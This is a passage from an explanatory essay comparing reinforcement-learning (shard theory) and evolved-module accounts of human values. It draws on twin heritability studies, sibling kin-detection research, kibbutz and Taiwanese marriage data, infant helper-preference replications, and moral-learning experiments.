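Pope was surprised that Miller saw shard theory as a blank-slate theory. He guessed that genes explain roughly half of the differences in any given trait, including values. He said the theory is mainly about how genes can affect values and doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

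He also saw no reason for innate rewards to be the same in everyone. Breeders managed to domesticate foxes, which he took as a sign that foxes already differed genetically in their reward circuits, though they may have differed mainly in how easily they were frightened. This reply makes shard theory compatible with Miller's evidence, but also with almost any other heritability, so a finding of 40% doesn't support the theory.

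Byrnes thinks a learning account predicts both of Miller's findings. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* contrasts two views of how reinforcement works over a lifetime. In one, children acquire habits of thought and behaviour and keep them for life. In the other, people continue to learn and gradually settle into whatever their own reward function favours in their current surroundings. Byrnes thinks the second is mostly right, although childhood phobias sometimes last and regional accents certainly do. If so, inherited differences in reward functions should make adults' values heritable.

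Parents have limited control over this process. Byrnes imagines a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding in themselves. The child might have such thoughts 3,000 times a day, while the parents praise obedience only a few times. The parents also can't see which thoughts the child is having, so they will sometimes reward the wrong ones.

In Byrnes's account, heritability can rise with age because people take time to come across the things that suit them. His example is a girl whose innate rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas, but who grows up without hearing them. As an adult she meets people who hold such views and finds their arguments attractive. Byrnes also expects the reward function to change as the body develops, for example at puberty. Pope added a comparison with artificial reinforcement learners, which act at random at first and whose behavior comes to reflect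 their reward function only through training.

Byrnes cites the fading of parental influence in heritability studies as one of his reasons for believing that learning continues, so he can't also count it as a successful prediction. His other reasons don't depend on twin studies. Attitudes toward same-sex marriage have changed across whole societies, and people can behave very differently with their friends than with their families. A reader of the essay reasonably objected that a person may be free to change and still not live long enough to find the way of life that would suit them best. Early experiences could then have lasting effects even though learning never stops.

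### Two learners

An invented example can test whether inherited rewards and continued learning would produce both findings. Anna and Beth update their stored values after each experience, with a learning rate of 0.2. Their one inherited difference is that an evening in company gives Anna a reward of 1.2 and Beth a reward of 0.8. An evening with a book gives each of them 1.0. Neither has any expectation about company at first.

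| Evenings spent in company | Value of company to Anna | Value of company to Beth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Byrnes and Pope are right that the inherited difference has no effect on people's values at birth and needs a lot of experience to have its full effect.

Now suppose their parents keep both girls at home with books throughout childhood. Reading reaches a stored value of 1.0, and company stays at zero. If learning stopped at 18, both would be readers for life and the inherited difference would never show. If learning continues, Anna comes to prefer company after nine evenings in company, when its value reaches 1.04. Beth never does, because company is worth at most 0.8 to her.

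But Anna wouldn't choose those nine evenings herself, since a book has the higher stored value each time. She needs a push, such as moving in with sociable flatmates. Byrnes assumes that most lives contain enough of these pushes, which he calls "shaking the jar", because people move house, change jobs and fall in love.

Suppose researchers study many pairs of twins with inherited differences like Anna and Beth's, and that inherited rewards at full strength, family habits and individual experience each add one unit to the variance of a value, the usual measure of how much people differ. In small children who have spent only three evenings in company, the inherited rewards have 49% of their full effect, so they add 0.49², or 0.24 units. The heritability is 0.24 / 2.24 = 0.11, and the shared environment accounts for 1 / 2.24 = 0.45 of the variance. In adults, the inherited rewards add a full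 unit and the family habits have worn off, so the heritability is 1/2 = 0.50 and the shared environment accounts for none of the variance. If learning had stopped in childhood, the heritability would have stayed at 0.11.

Reinforcement learning can therefore produce both of Miller's findings, but it doesn't have to. If individual experience added ten units by adulthood, heritability would fall slightly, to 1/11, or about 0.09. A learning theorist who wants to predict a rise has to say in advance how much people's experiences differ and how many alternatives they try.

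### What a culture teaches everyone

Miller counted the experience of growing up in the same culture as part of the shared family environment. One of his readers objected that twin studies almost always take place within one culture, so they can only explain differences between its members. All the children in the Israeli study were Jewish, for example, so the study can't show why they were Jewish and not Hindu.

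The heritability of a value can stay the same even when a whole population's values change. If a new government persuaded everyone in a country to rate obedience two points higher than before, twins would be exactly as alike, relative to other people, as they were, so the heritability of valuing obedience would not change. American opinion on same-sex marriage moved from broad opposition to broad support in about a generation, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Genes can still account for a good part of the differences between Americans both before and after such a change.

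The German study may show an effect of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 6, the children gave benevolence an average of about 4.8 and power about 2.4. Their parents also rated benevolence highest and power lowest. Kandler and colleagues suggest that societies teach nearly everyone to value benevolence because it helps a society function, and to value power less because it leads to conflict. Parents could then strongly influence their children's values without a twin study detecting it, because most parents teach the same thing. However, an innate reward for kindness that everybody shares would produce the same averages, so the averages don't favour either explanation.

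### What the twin data exclude

The evidence counts against one version of the reinforcement account, which assumes that everyone has the same innate rewards, that parents largely control what their children find rewarding, and that people keep their childhood values for life. If all three assumptions were true, adults who grew up together would be much more alike than their genes alone would make them. For most values they aren't, although religious values are a partial exception, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Pope rejects the assumption of identical innate rewards, and Byrnes rejects all three.

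The data also show that genes do not fully determine a person's values. In the German study, the correlations between identical twins ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the value, whereas complete genetic control would make them close to 1. This does not count against the modular theory, because hardly any evolutionary psychologist believes in complete genetic control.

High heritability doesn't much support the modular theory either, since a module that is the same in everyone would produce no heritable differences. The data may even conflict with versions of the theory in which a family's circumstances set a module for life. Siblings raised in those circumstances should be alike as adults, which would appear as a shared-environment effect. Those effects are small, which counts against such modules unless the relevant cues differ between children in the same home.

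Twin data barely distinguish between the two versions that remain, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Byrnes expects values to be heritable because innate rewards vary between people. A module theorist who allows for genetic variation also expects heritable values, and can explain why heritability rises with age by saying that some mechanisms, such as those for mating and parenting, only mature later.

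If children born in Korea but adopted and raised in Sweden had the same average values as other Swedes, genes would be unlikely to explain the average difference between the two countries. Their age at adoption would help test whether learning continues. If Byrnes is right, people adopted at eight should eventually have much the same values as people adopted as babies. If childhood values persist, those adopted at eight should still, at forty, have values closer to Koreans' than those adopted as babies.

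Such a study would have to account for time spent in institutions, which is often longer for children adopted later and may affect their values in other ways. Researchers could also include children who moved to Sweden at eight with their own parents. These children would still encounter Korean values at home, so if they too ended up with values like those of other Swedes, the case for continued learning would be stronger.

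## What would show that a value comes from an evolved module?

Since twin studies can't detect a module that is the same in everyone, researchers testing for one have to predict which experiences should change a value if the module exists, and which shouldn't. They have done this most thoroughly for feelings about siblings. They have also looked for moral preferences in infants who have had little time to learn any.

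### The marks of a module

Evolutionary psychologists usually point to three signs that a mechanism evolved for a purpose. It responds to specific inputs, its design fits a problem that ancestors faced again and again, and it develops early, or at least reliably, in nearly everyone. Fodor's stricter list includes speed, automatic operation, a fixed place in the brain and characteristic ways of breaking down. His main requirement is that a module can't use what the rest of the mind knows. For example, in a drawing by Roger Shepard, a monster chasing another down a corridor looks larger than the one it chases, even to people who know that the two are the same size on the page.

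Psychologists and philosophers have argued for about 40 years over how modular the mind is. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the debate confuses levels of analysis. The intentional level describes a person who has beliefs and makes decisions, the functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes cells and chemicals. Pietraszewski and Wertz compare these levels to the taste of vanilla ice cream, the molecule responsible for the taste, and the particles that make up the molecule. Leaving the taste out of a drawing of the molecule doesn't make the drawing incomplete.

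On their reading, Fodor was working at the intentional level, and his modules are the parts of the mind beyond a person's deliberate control. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where mechanisms also produce deliberate thought.

If this is right, several common objections to evolved modules fail. Evidence that people think slowly and consciously about whom to trust doesn't count against an evolved mechanism for trust, because natural selection could have produced a slow and conscious one. Two modules can also share parts, just as making a chair and making a canoe both require a saw. And there is no correct number of modules to find, because mechanisms can contain other mechanisms, as the digestive system contains the small intestine and the tiny projections that line it.

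But this defence leaves the general claim with little content. Pietraszewski and Wertz call it "boringly axiomatic" that the mind consists of evolved functions, their by-products and noise, and they count learning mechanisms among the evolved functions. Pope and Turner's innate reward for sugar would then be a module too, and no experiment on values could distinguish the modular theory from shard theory unless the modular theory made claims about particular mechanisms. Pietraszewski and Wertz ask theorists to specify a mechanism's inputs, how it processes them and its outputs. The inputs must have recurred in ancestral environments, and the mechanism as described must be able to solve its problem without an intelligent agent inside it.

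Specific inputs are the easiest of the three marks to test. Researchers can change a cue, or find people who encountered it by chance, and see whether the expected value changes while others stay the same. Selective fear learning and taste aversion in animals are evidence of this kind. A good fit between design and problem is weak evidence if the theorist notices it only after the behaviour is known, since learning also tends to produce behaviour that suits the circumstances. The evidence is much stronger if the theorist predicts an odd detail that makes sense only as a solution to the ancestral problem.

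The early appearance of a value is evidence against learning only if the infant has had no real chance to learn it. Its appearance in nearly every child is even weaker evidence, because nearly every child also learns that cups break when dropped on a stone floor.

### Two cues to a sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, tested the two cues that they think the mind uses to recognise siblings. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. In ancestral conditions, that baby was almost always a sibling, but only an older child can have this cue. A younger child has to rely on how many years the two live together while their parents look after them.

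The kinship index is their term for the mind's estimate of how closely someone is related to oneself. They expected it to affect altruism, sexual aversion and, as a by-product of that aversion, how wrong people think incest is between others. Because the newborn cue is more reliable, they predicted that it would largely or completely override the cue of years spent living together.

Suppose that the index runs from 0 to 1, that each year together adds a sixteenth, and that seeing one's mother with the newborn sets it to 1 immediately. A boy who has lived with his older sister for four years has an index of 0.25 for her. After eight years it is 0.5. Her index for him has been 1 since he was a baby, and the extra years make no difference to it. If the mind simply added the two cues together, her index would have kept rising as well. (The sixteen years are a rough match to the data, in which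 14 to 18 years together produced about the same feelings as the newborn cue.)

More than 600 people took part. The researchers asked 154 of them how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month, and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Another 186 people ranked 19 offences, including consensual sex and marriage between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were. A group of 455, including some who ranked the offences, rated how disgusting they would find sex or passionate kissing with their own sibling. Nearly all the women gave the highest possible rating, so the researchers analysed only the men's ratings. Most of the 455 also ranked several acts, including sexual contact with a sibling, by how disgusting they were.

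The researchers inferred the newborn cue from family history. They assumed it was present for participants who had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain they had the same mother. The table shows how strongly the number of years lived together correlated with each measure.

| Measure | Cases | Correlation without the newborn cue | Correlation with the newborn cue | p-value for the difference in effect |
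|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 287 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 74 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Disgust rating (men only) | 246 | 0.24 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Disgust ranking | 243 | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.003 |

As predicted, more years together went with more altruism and more aversion among people who had not seen the sibling as a newborn, but made little difference among those who had. The effect was not statistically significant for moral opposition, for which the sample was much smaller. The tests were also weighted toward effects in the predicted direction, which makes the p-values lower than those from ordinary two-sided tests.

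Only older siblings can have both cues. In 128 pairs, the newborn cue still predicted altruism after the researchers controlled for years together (partial correlation 0.22). When they controlled for the newborn cue instead, years together barely predicted altruism (0.04). The results for moral opposition were similar, but came from only 30 people.

The evidence that the newborn cue increases sexual aversion is weaker than the evidence that it increases altruism. People with the cue scored clearly higher on altruism (8.49 versus 6.97 on a scale that ran to 16). They also scored higher on all three measures of aversion to incest, but none of these differences was significant. This may be because many people without the cue had lived with the sibling for most of their childhood, so their aversion should have been high as well.

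The override might also partly reflect a narrower range of years lived together among people with the newborn cue. An older child who was present from a sibling's birth has usually lived with that sibling ever since, so their years together depend mostly on the age gap. The group without the cue includes step-siblings, who may have lived together for two years or for fifteen. A narrow range makes a correlation smaller but doesn't by itself flatten the slope, and the slopes were close to zero for people with the cue. A narrow range does make the slope estimates less certain, especially for moral opposition, where only 27 people had the cue.

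### Is it really about kinship?

Lieberman and colleagues found that, among people without the newborn cue, moral opposition to incest increased with the years they had spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with one of the same sex (a correlation of −0.01 in 30 people). This counts against the explanation that children in stable, traditional families both live with their siblings for longer and learn stricter morals, because that upbringing should have affected both groups. The difference makes the evolutionary explanation more convincing, because only an opposite-sex sibling poses a risk of inbreeding, although 30 people is a small sample.

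The number of years siblings lived together also had no positive correlation with moral judgments unrelated to incest, and did not predict how generous people considered themselves in general. But it did correlate with opposition to incest between mothers and sons, which the kinship index for a sibling shouldn't affect. The researchers suggest that this correlation is spurious, because children who live with their siblings for longer also tend to live with their mothers for longer.

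They also compared the effect of years lived together with the effect of beliefs about relatedness. Among people who knew that an older step- or adoptive sibling was not related to them by blood, more years together still went with more altruism (22 pairs) and, in men, more disgust at the idea of sex with the sibling (16 pairs). In the larger group of people with older siblings, years together predicted all three aversion measures better than beliefs did, but beliefs predicted altruism better. Beliefs had a clear effect on altruism after controlling for years (0.29), while the effect of years after controlling for beliefs was only marginal (0.12). People seem to help full siblings partly because they know they are full siblings, however long they have lived together.

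Questionnaire studies in other countries have since linked both cues to altruism towards siblings, so the American results are less likely to be a fluke. But these studies share the original study's main weakness, which is that nobody assigned children at random to live together or to see their mother with a baby.

### Kibbutzim and Taiwanese child brides

In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who grow up together find each other less sexually attractive as adults. Researchers later tested this by studying unrelated people who had grown up together.

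On Israeli kibbutzim, children of about the same age used to eat, play and sleep together in a children's house. In 1971 Joseph Shepher reported that only 14 of nearly 3,000 marriages of people from kibbutzim were between members of the same peer group. None of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together.

In parts of Taiwan, families used to adopt a small girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these "minor marriages" produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than arranged marriages between people who had met as adults. The effects were strongest when the girl joined the family very young.

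Both findings fit Westermarck's hypothesis, but the evidence is indirect. As Lieberman and colleagues point out, marriage, fertility and divorce records don't measure desire directly. Kibbutz peers may have married outside their group because they were all the same age and many women prefer a slightly older husband, or because they met new people during military service. A Taiwanese girl might have resented the family that took her in, or might have had less food and worse care than its own children. Wolf's comparison of girls adopted at different ages weakens the resentment explanation, because a girl of eight had as much reason to resent her adoption as a baby did, and probably understood it better.

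The sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai challenged the kibbutz evidence in 2009. They interviewed 60 people who had grown up in children's houses and found little sign of sexual aversion. Some remembered being attracted to their peers, and others had been indifferent. Shor and Simchai suggested that peers avoided relationships largely because their groups were so close-knit. This seriously weakens the marriage statistics as evidence of aversion, since people can avoid marrying someone without finding the idea disgusting. But the interviewees were describing feelings from many years before, which weakens Shor and Simchai's evidence too.

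In 2012 Lieberman and the psychologist Thalma Lobel surveyed adults raised on kibbutzim and found that those who had lived with a peer for longer reported more altruism and more sexual aversion towards that peer. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Aversion could increase with years together and still be too weak in most people for them to describe it as disgust. The modular account would even predict a weak effect, because kibbutz children did not see their own mothers caring for their peers as newborns.

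Wolf's Taiwanese data suggest that early childhood matters most, whereas Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together usually predicted people's feelings better than the age at which they began living together. They suggest that the newborn cue may explain earlier evidence of a sensitive period. A boy would have seen his own mother care for a girl adopted as a baby, but not for one adopted at eight, who would have been past infancy. This explanation can be tested because it predicts that very early adoption should reduce the husband's desire more than the wife's, as long as he was old enough to notice the baby.

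### What a learning account would have to add

Lieberman and colleagues argue that children can't learn which cues indicate kinship. To discover that living together predicts relatedness, a child would already need to know who its relatives were, and nothing in its experience reveals this directly. The argument rules out learning which cues predict relatedness, but it doesn't rule out reinforcement learning, which can produce affection without identifying relatives. A child who spends years playing and eating with another child gets many rewards in the other's company, so affection should develop whether or not they are related.

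A reinforcement theorist could explain the sexual aversion by assuming that parents punish sexual play between children in the same home. More years together would mean more punishment, and parents have more reason to watch a brother and sister than two brothers. With these assumptions, a learning account can explain why both altruism and aversion increase with years together, including among step-siblings. UC Santa Barbara announced the 2007 findings as evidence that the feelings are not primarily a result of socialisation by parents or peers. This claim goes further than the data, because the study compared people's family histories with their feelings and did not measure what their parents had praised or punished.

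The override is harder to explain by learning. For altruism, a theorist could say that an older child gets so much praise for being kind to a baby that the baby's value to the child soon nears its maximum. At the learning rate of 0.2 used in the example of the child and the fruit, a value reaches 99% of its maximum after twenty rewards. If all twenty came in the first year, the next fifteen years would hardly change the value.

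But praising a child for being kind to a baby sibling doesn't teach the child to find sex with that sibling repugnant as an adult. The theorist would need a second kind of early experience that teaches sexual aversion and is strongest in the same children. The modular account explains both effects with one kinship index, and its supporters predicted the override before they looked for it. So the findings favour the modular account, but less strongly than they would if the newborn cue had clearly increased aversion as well as altruism.

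The other option for a reinforcement theorist is to accept that the index is innate. Byrnes could do this if the index were in the hypothalamus or brainstem. If it adjusted how rewarding different kinds of contact with a person are, his account would predict everything about siblings that the modular account does. Pope and Turner could accept an innate index too, but they would be adding a detailed social mechanism to a list of innate features that they meant to keep short.

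Families in which the cues and the rewards vary separately would be more informative. Suppose a mother was too ill to look after her newborn, so an aunt in another house did it for the first year. The baby then came home, and the older child got the usual praise for being kind. The modular account predicts that the older child will respond to the number of years they live together, as younger siblings do. If reward alone produces the value, the missing first year should matter only as far as it reduced the praise and the play.

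### Do infants prefer helpers?

Adults have had decades to learn whom to like, so researchers have also looked for moral preferences in infants. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom had babies watch a puppet show in which a wooden character with large eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up from below, and another pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the babies a choice between the helper and the character that had pushed the climber down. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people evaluate others morally before they can have learned to.

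Critics proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies might like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, responded with experiments that compared the effect of bouncing with that of a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. She concluded that babies preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, which suggests that they understood what the climber was trying to do.

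Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference. In the original study of a related puppet show, where characters help or hinder someone trying to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate this, once as faithfully as they could, and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill show with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. This result is weaker evidence against the preference than it looks, because even if 60% of all infants preferred helpers, 16 or fewer in a sample of 32 would choose the helper about one time in six.

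The largest study doesn't have this problem. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Kelsey Lucca and a team in the ManyBabies network, reports a preregistered replication of the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. The team tested 1,018 infants and analyzed results from 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50% or from the other. The journal published a correction to the article later that year.

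With about 300 infants in the social condition, chance could shift the percentage who chose the helper by about six points in either direction. If 60% of infants really preferred the helper in this version of the task, a result as low as 49% would occur only about once in 10,000 studies. The original result, in which 26 of 28 infants chose the helper, therefore almost certainly exaggerated the preference. The ManyBabies team concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, does not exist, or develops later.

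### The response to the failed replication

Supporters of early social evaluation point out that the hill is only one of several tasks. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) cites meta-analyses that include failed replications and still find an overall preference for helpful characters. Infants in other experiments have preferred characters who comfort someone in distress, protect a victim or share fairly. One quirk of the puppets is unlikely to explain such varied results. But a meta-analysis can inherit the biases of the studies in it. If researchers tend not to publish small studies with disappointing results, combining the published ones overestimates the preference.

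Woo and colleagues used a task that had shown a larger effect than the box task in earlier studies. A character loses its ball, and other characters either return it or run off with it. They tested 141 eleven-month-olds over video calls in three preregistered experiments and measured how long the infants looked at each character instead of asking them to reach. In the first experiment, the infants looked more at the helpers than at the hinderers. This supports some kind of preference at eleven months, but it doesn't support the hill result, because the task, the measure and the ages were all different.

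The other two experiments provide more evidence about what such a preference could be for. In one, each inconsistent character behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. The infants preferred the more helpful character in only one of the planned analyses. They also didn't look longer when the behaviour changed, so they may not have noticed the change. In the last experiment, the opposite act came first, and the infants showed no preference.

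This counts against the idea that the preference evolved for choosing good companions. Real people are inconsistent, so a mechanism that fails after one unusual act out of five would often be useless outside the laboratory. Earlier research suggests that infants of 15 to 18 months cope better with mixed behaviour. Either maturation or learning could explain this, and Woo and colleagues describe both as possible ways that people come to form impressions of others.

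Even a reliable preference for helpers at six months wouldn't rule out learning. By that age, adults have fed, lifted and comforted a baby thousands of times, and help has regularly come before reward. Shard theory would predict some liking for helpers from this alone, though it would need to explain how the liking extends from people who have helped the baby to a wooden triangle that helps a wooden circle.

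### Five days old

Testing newborns avoids most of this difficulty. In 2025 Alessandra Geraci, working with Hamlin and others, reported an experiment with babies about five days old. The babies watched simple animations and looked longer when one shape helped another than when one hindered another. They also looked longer when one shape approached another than when one avoided another. They showed no such preference in control scenes without the social interaction.

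Five-day-old babies have had very little time to learn that helping is good, so the finding, if correct, favours some innate preparation. It is less clear what it shows about values, because the babies only looked longer at a scene, whereas the older infants in the hill experiment had to choose between characters. Babies also look longer at things that are surprising or easier to follow, so looking longer at something doesn't mean liking it. A brainstem circuit that turns the eyes towards certain patterns of movement could produce the result without representing help. Such a circuit would still be an evolved mechanism, but a much simpler one than a moral sense, and it would be as consistent with Byrnes's theory as with Cosmides and Tooby's. It could help the baby start learning by directing attention to friendly interactions.

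The result also needs an independent replication. The history of the hill experiment is a good reason to wait for one, and newborns are harder to test than ten-month-olds because they sleep most of the day.

### If the module matures later

A defender of evolved morality can accept the ManyBabies result and say that the module matures after infancy. This is biologically reasonable, because evolved traits such as beards can appear long after birth, and a one-year-old makes few decisions about whom to cooperate with. A null result in infants therefore refutes only the claim that the preference is present by that age.

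The defence also weakens the support that the theory can gain from a positive result. Suppose, as an invented example, that the theory says the module works by six months and so gives a probability of 0.9 to a preference for helpers at that age, while a learning account gives it 0.3. Someone who starts at even odds would become 75% confident in the module after finding the preference, and about 13% confident after finding none. Now suppose the theory says only that the module appears at some point in childhood, and so gives the preference at six months a probability of 0.5. Finding no preference would lower their confidence only to about 42%, but finding one would raise it only to about 63%.

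The vaguer theory loses less support if the experiment fails because it would have gained less if the experiment had succeeded. Supporters who presented the 2007 result as strong evidence for an innate moral sense were relying on the precise version of the theory. If they use the vague version to interpret the replication, they must also treat the 2007 result as weaker evidence.

Proponents of the late-maturing version could make it precise again by saying at what age the preference appears and what determines that age. If maturation determines it, children who have seen very different amounts of helping should begin to prefer helpers at about the same age, much as milk teeth fall out at about the same age in different homes. If learning determines it, children who see more helping should show the preference earlier. A researcher would first have to measure how much helping each child sees,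 then test for the preference in enough families to separate the effect of seeing help from the effect of inheriting genes from helpful parents.

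## Do people's values change when the rewards change?

If people learn their values by reinforcement, changing what brings reward should change what they care about. Researchers have tested this on adults facing moral dilemmas, toddlers who received toys for helping, and schoolchildren who spent a year with a mentor. Testing this is difficult because rewards can change what people do without changing what they value.

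### A changed value or a changed tactic

Suppose a father pays his son for every book he reads, and the boy starts reading each evening. He may have come to like books. Or he may have found a new way to get money, which he already wanted, without any change in his values.

One sign of a changed value is transfer, for example if the boy starts choosing books at a friend's house, where nobody pays him. Another is persistence, if he keeps reading after his father tells him the payments have stopped. A third is endorsement, if he now thinks reading is worthwhile and would recommend it to others.

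None of these signs is conclusive by itself. The boy might keep reading out of habit, since Collins's experiments suggest that repetition alone can strengthen an action. He might read elsewhere because he hopes other adults will pay too, and he might praise books to please his father. But a boy who read only to get rewards would rarely show all three signs.

### Learning from the results of moral decisions

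In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) studied how people choose between following a moral rule and weighing costs and benefits. Participants faced realistic dilemmas in which the two strategies favoured different options. They saw the outcome of each decision before facing the next dilemma.

The researchers controlled how participants' decisions turned out. In one condition, decisions based on costs and benefits consistently turned out well and rule-based decisions turned out badly. In the other, the outcomes were reversed. An earlier version of the work, *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making* (2024), reports that over 13 decisions, 387 participants shifted both their decisions and their ratings of what was morally right towards whichever strategy had worked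 better, apparently without noticing.

The change also affected their answers to the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which asks how far people agree with utilitarian statements, for example that it can be right to harm an innocent person to help several others. In the later version, which covers four experiments and 2,328 participants, Maier and colleagues found that the learning also carried over to decisions about donating real money.

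Each dilemma was different, so learning the value of a particular action would have been little help in the next one. Maier and colleagues' computational models suggest that many participants learned a value for each strategy instead. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. A good result counts as 1 and a bad one as −1, and the difference between the actual and expected result, called the prediction error, changes the value of the strategy that was used.

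Suppose both strategies start at zero and the learning rate is 0.2. After five good results from following rules and five bad ones from weighing costs and benefits, the stored values are 0.67 and −0.67. A standard formula turns the difference between them into a choice:

probability of following the rule = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.34)) = 0.79

The learner started at 0.50, so ten decisions are enough for a large shift. These numbers are invented, but they show that a change within 13 decisions doesn't require an unusually fast learner.

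The experiments therefore provide good evidence of transfer and some evidence of endorsement, but they don't show that the change lasts for months or years. If 13 decisions can move people towards rules, another 13 may well move them back.

People could also show this transfer while keeping the same ultimate goal. Someone who cares only about good consequences might learn that rules are a better guide to them than personal calculation. Tahmasebi and colleagues note that following rules can be a shortcut to the best results. Such a person would agree less with utilitarian statements on the questionnaire and might donate differently. Researchers could test this explanation with dilemmas in which everyone knows exactly what each option will lead to. If participants who had seen rules succeed still favoured the rule when it clearly led to a worse result, they would have come to value the rule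 itself.

The results of a decision can only act as rewards if participants already care about them. According to UC Irvine's summary of a 2026 talk by Lieder, *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, people relied more on whichever strategy had led to results they considered morally better. A person who didn't care what happened to strangers in a story would have had nothing to learn from those results. The experiments show how existing concern for others can shape more specific moral convictions, but they don't explain where that concern comes from.

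Lieder also argues that attention determines what people learn. People who focus on how their actions affected distant strangers give strangers more weight in later decisions, while those who focus mainly on their own group become more tribal. This form of credit assignment makes a person's reinforcement history harder to reconstruct, because two people could make the same decision with the same result and learn opposite lessons if they noticed different parts of it.

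### An arbitrary rule against a larger group

Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, taught people to make moral choices using a rule with no moral content. Participants imagined that they could save only one of two groups of hostages held by kidnappers. Each group appeared as the face of a die, with small human figures inside the circles. During 30 learning trials, both groups had the same number of people but different numbers of circles.

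After each choice, some participants learned whether it was "correct". For one set, the correct choice was always the group with fewer circles, and for another it was the group with more. A third set received no feedback. Participants learned the rules easily, and those who had to choose fewer circles did so about 94% of the time. In the first experiment, which had 130 participants, people kept following their rule after feedback stopped.

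The second experiment, with 240 new participants, made one group larger than the other in the 20 test trials, so the learned rule sometimes favoured saving the smaller group. The table shows how often participants saved the larger one.

| What participants had learned | When the larger group had fewer circles | When the larger group had more circles |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that favoured the larger group | 96% | 97% |
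| No rule from feedback | 89% | 85% |
| A rule that favoured the smaller group | 66% | 67% |

Kusev and colleagues emphasize that people dropped the rule when it conflicted with saving more lives, and most choices in the bottom row fit that description. But the rule still affected choices, since people with a conflicting rule saved the larger group 18 to 23 percentage points less often than people who had received no feedback.

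Kusev and colleagues also found that the better people had learned a conflicting rule, the less often they saved the larger group (correlations of −0.63 and −0.71). This seems to show that the best learners were the most likely to stick to the rule, although Kusev and colleagues interpret it as a sign of switching. Participants also differed widely. In the condition where they saved the larger group 66% of the time on average, the spread was so wide that some must have saved it less than a quarter of the time.

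Those participants may not have valued circles. The experimenters had called one choice correct 30 times without explaining why, so participants may have kept giving the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. No one asked them whether the rule was morally right. Kusev and colleagues also acknowledge that showing people the "correct" option might have been enough to produce the result, without any feedback on their own choices. The experiment is good evidence that people can quickly learn to follow an arbitrary rule and that many will abandon it for an older value, but weak evidence that the rule became a value.

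### Learning about consequences while values stay the same

Researchers can also use real harm instead of stories. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) had 36 participants make choices that could lead to moderately painful electric shocks for themselves or for a stranger. The researchers later delivered a tenth of the shocks.

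Each trial had two steps. Participants first chose between two pictures, each of which usually led to its own coloured zone but about 30% of the time led to the other. They then chose between two pictures in the zone they reached, and sometimes received a shock. The chances of a shock changed gradually, so participants had to keep learning.

The design separates model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a participant picks a picture that usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone and a shock. A model-free learner avoids that picture next time because it led to a shock. A model-based learner chooses it again because it is still the best way to avoid the yellow zone.

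Participants used both model-based and model-free learning, but they relied more on model-free learning when the stranger was at risk. The estimated weight on model-based learning was 0.45 when the stranger was at risk and 0.55 when they were at risk themselves. The difference came mainly from participants switching more often after they had hurt the stranger. This fits Cushman's view that stored values of actions contribute to the aversion to harming people, although the sample was small, with 36 participants.

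Participants in Lockwood and colleagues' study already wanted to avoid causing the stranger pain, so they only had to learn which pictures caused it. Their tactics changed, but this value could have stayed the same.

Tahmasebi and colleagues adapted the two-step design to a moral dilemma. In each of 125 trials, 130 participants directed a runaway wagon either towards a reservoir, where it might spread disease, or onto a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. A computer sent it the opposite way 30% of the time. When the wagon went where they had sent it, participants repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good result and 87.0% after a bad one. When the computer sent it the opposite way, the result made no difference (88.6% and 88.7%).

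Model-free learners would have favoured a choice after any good result, whichever track the wagon took. Model-based learners would have done the reverse after computer errors, because a good result on the track they hadn't chosen is a reason to choose it next time. If participants used a mixture of both, the two effects would cancel out after errors, as they did here. But the difference of three percentage points is small, and Tahmasebi and colleagues can't rule out that participants learned about tracks or keys rather than moral strategies.

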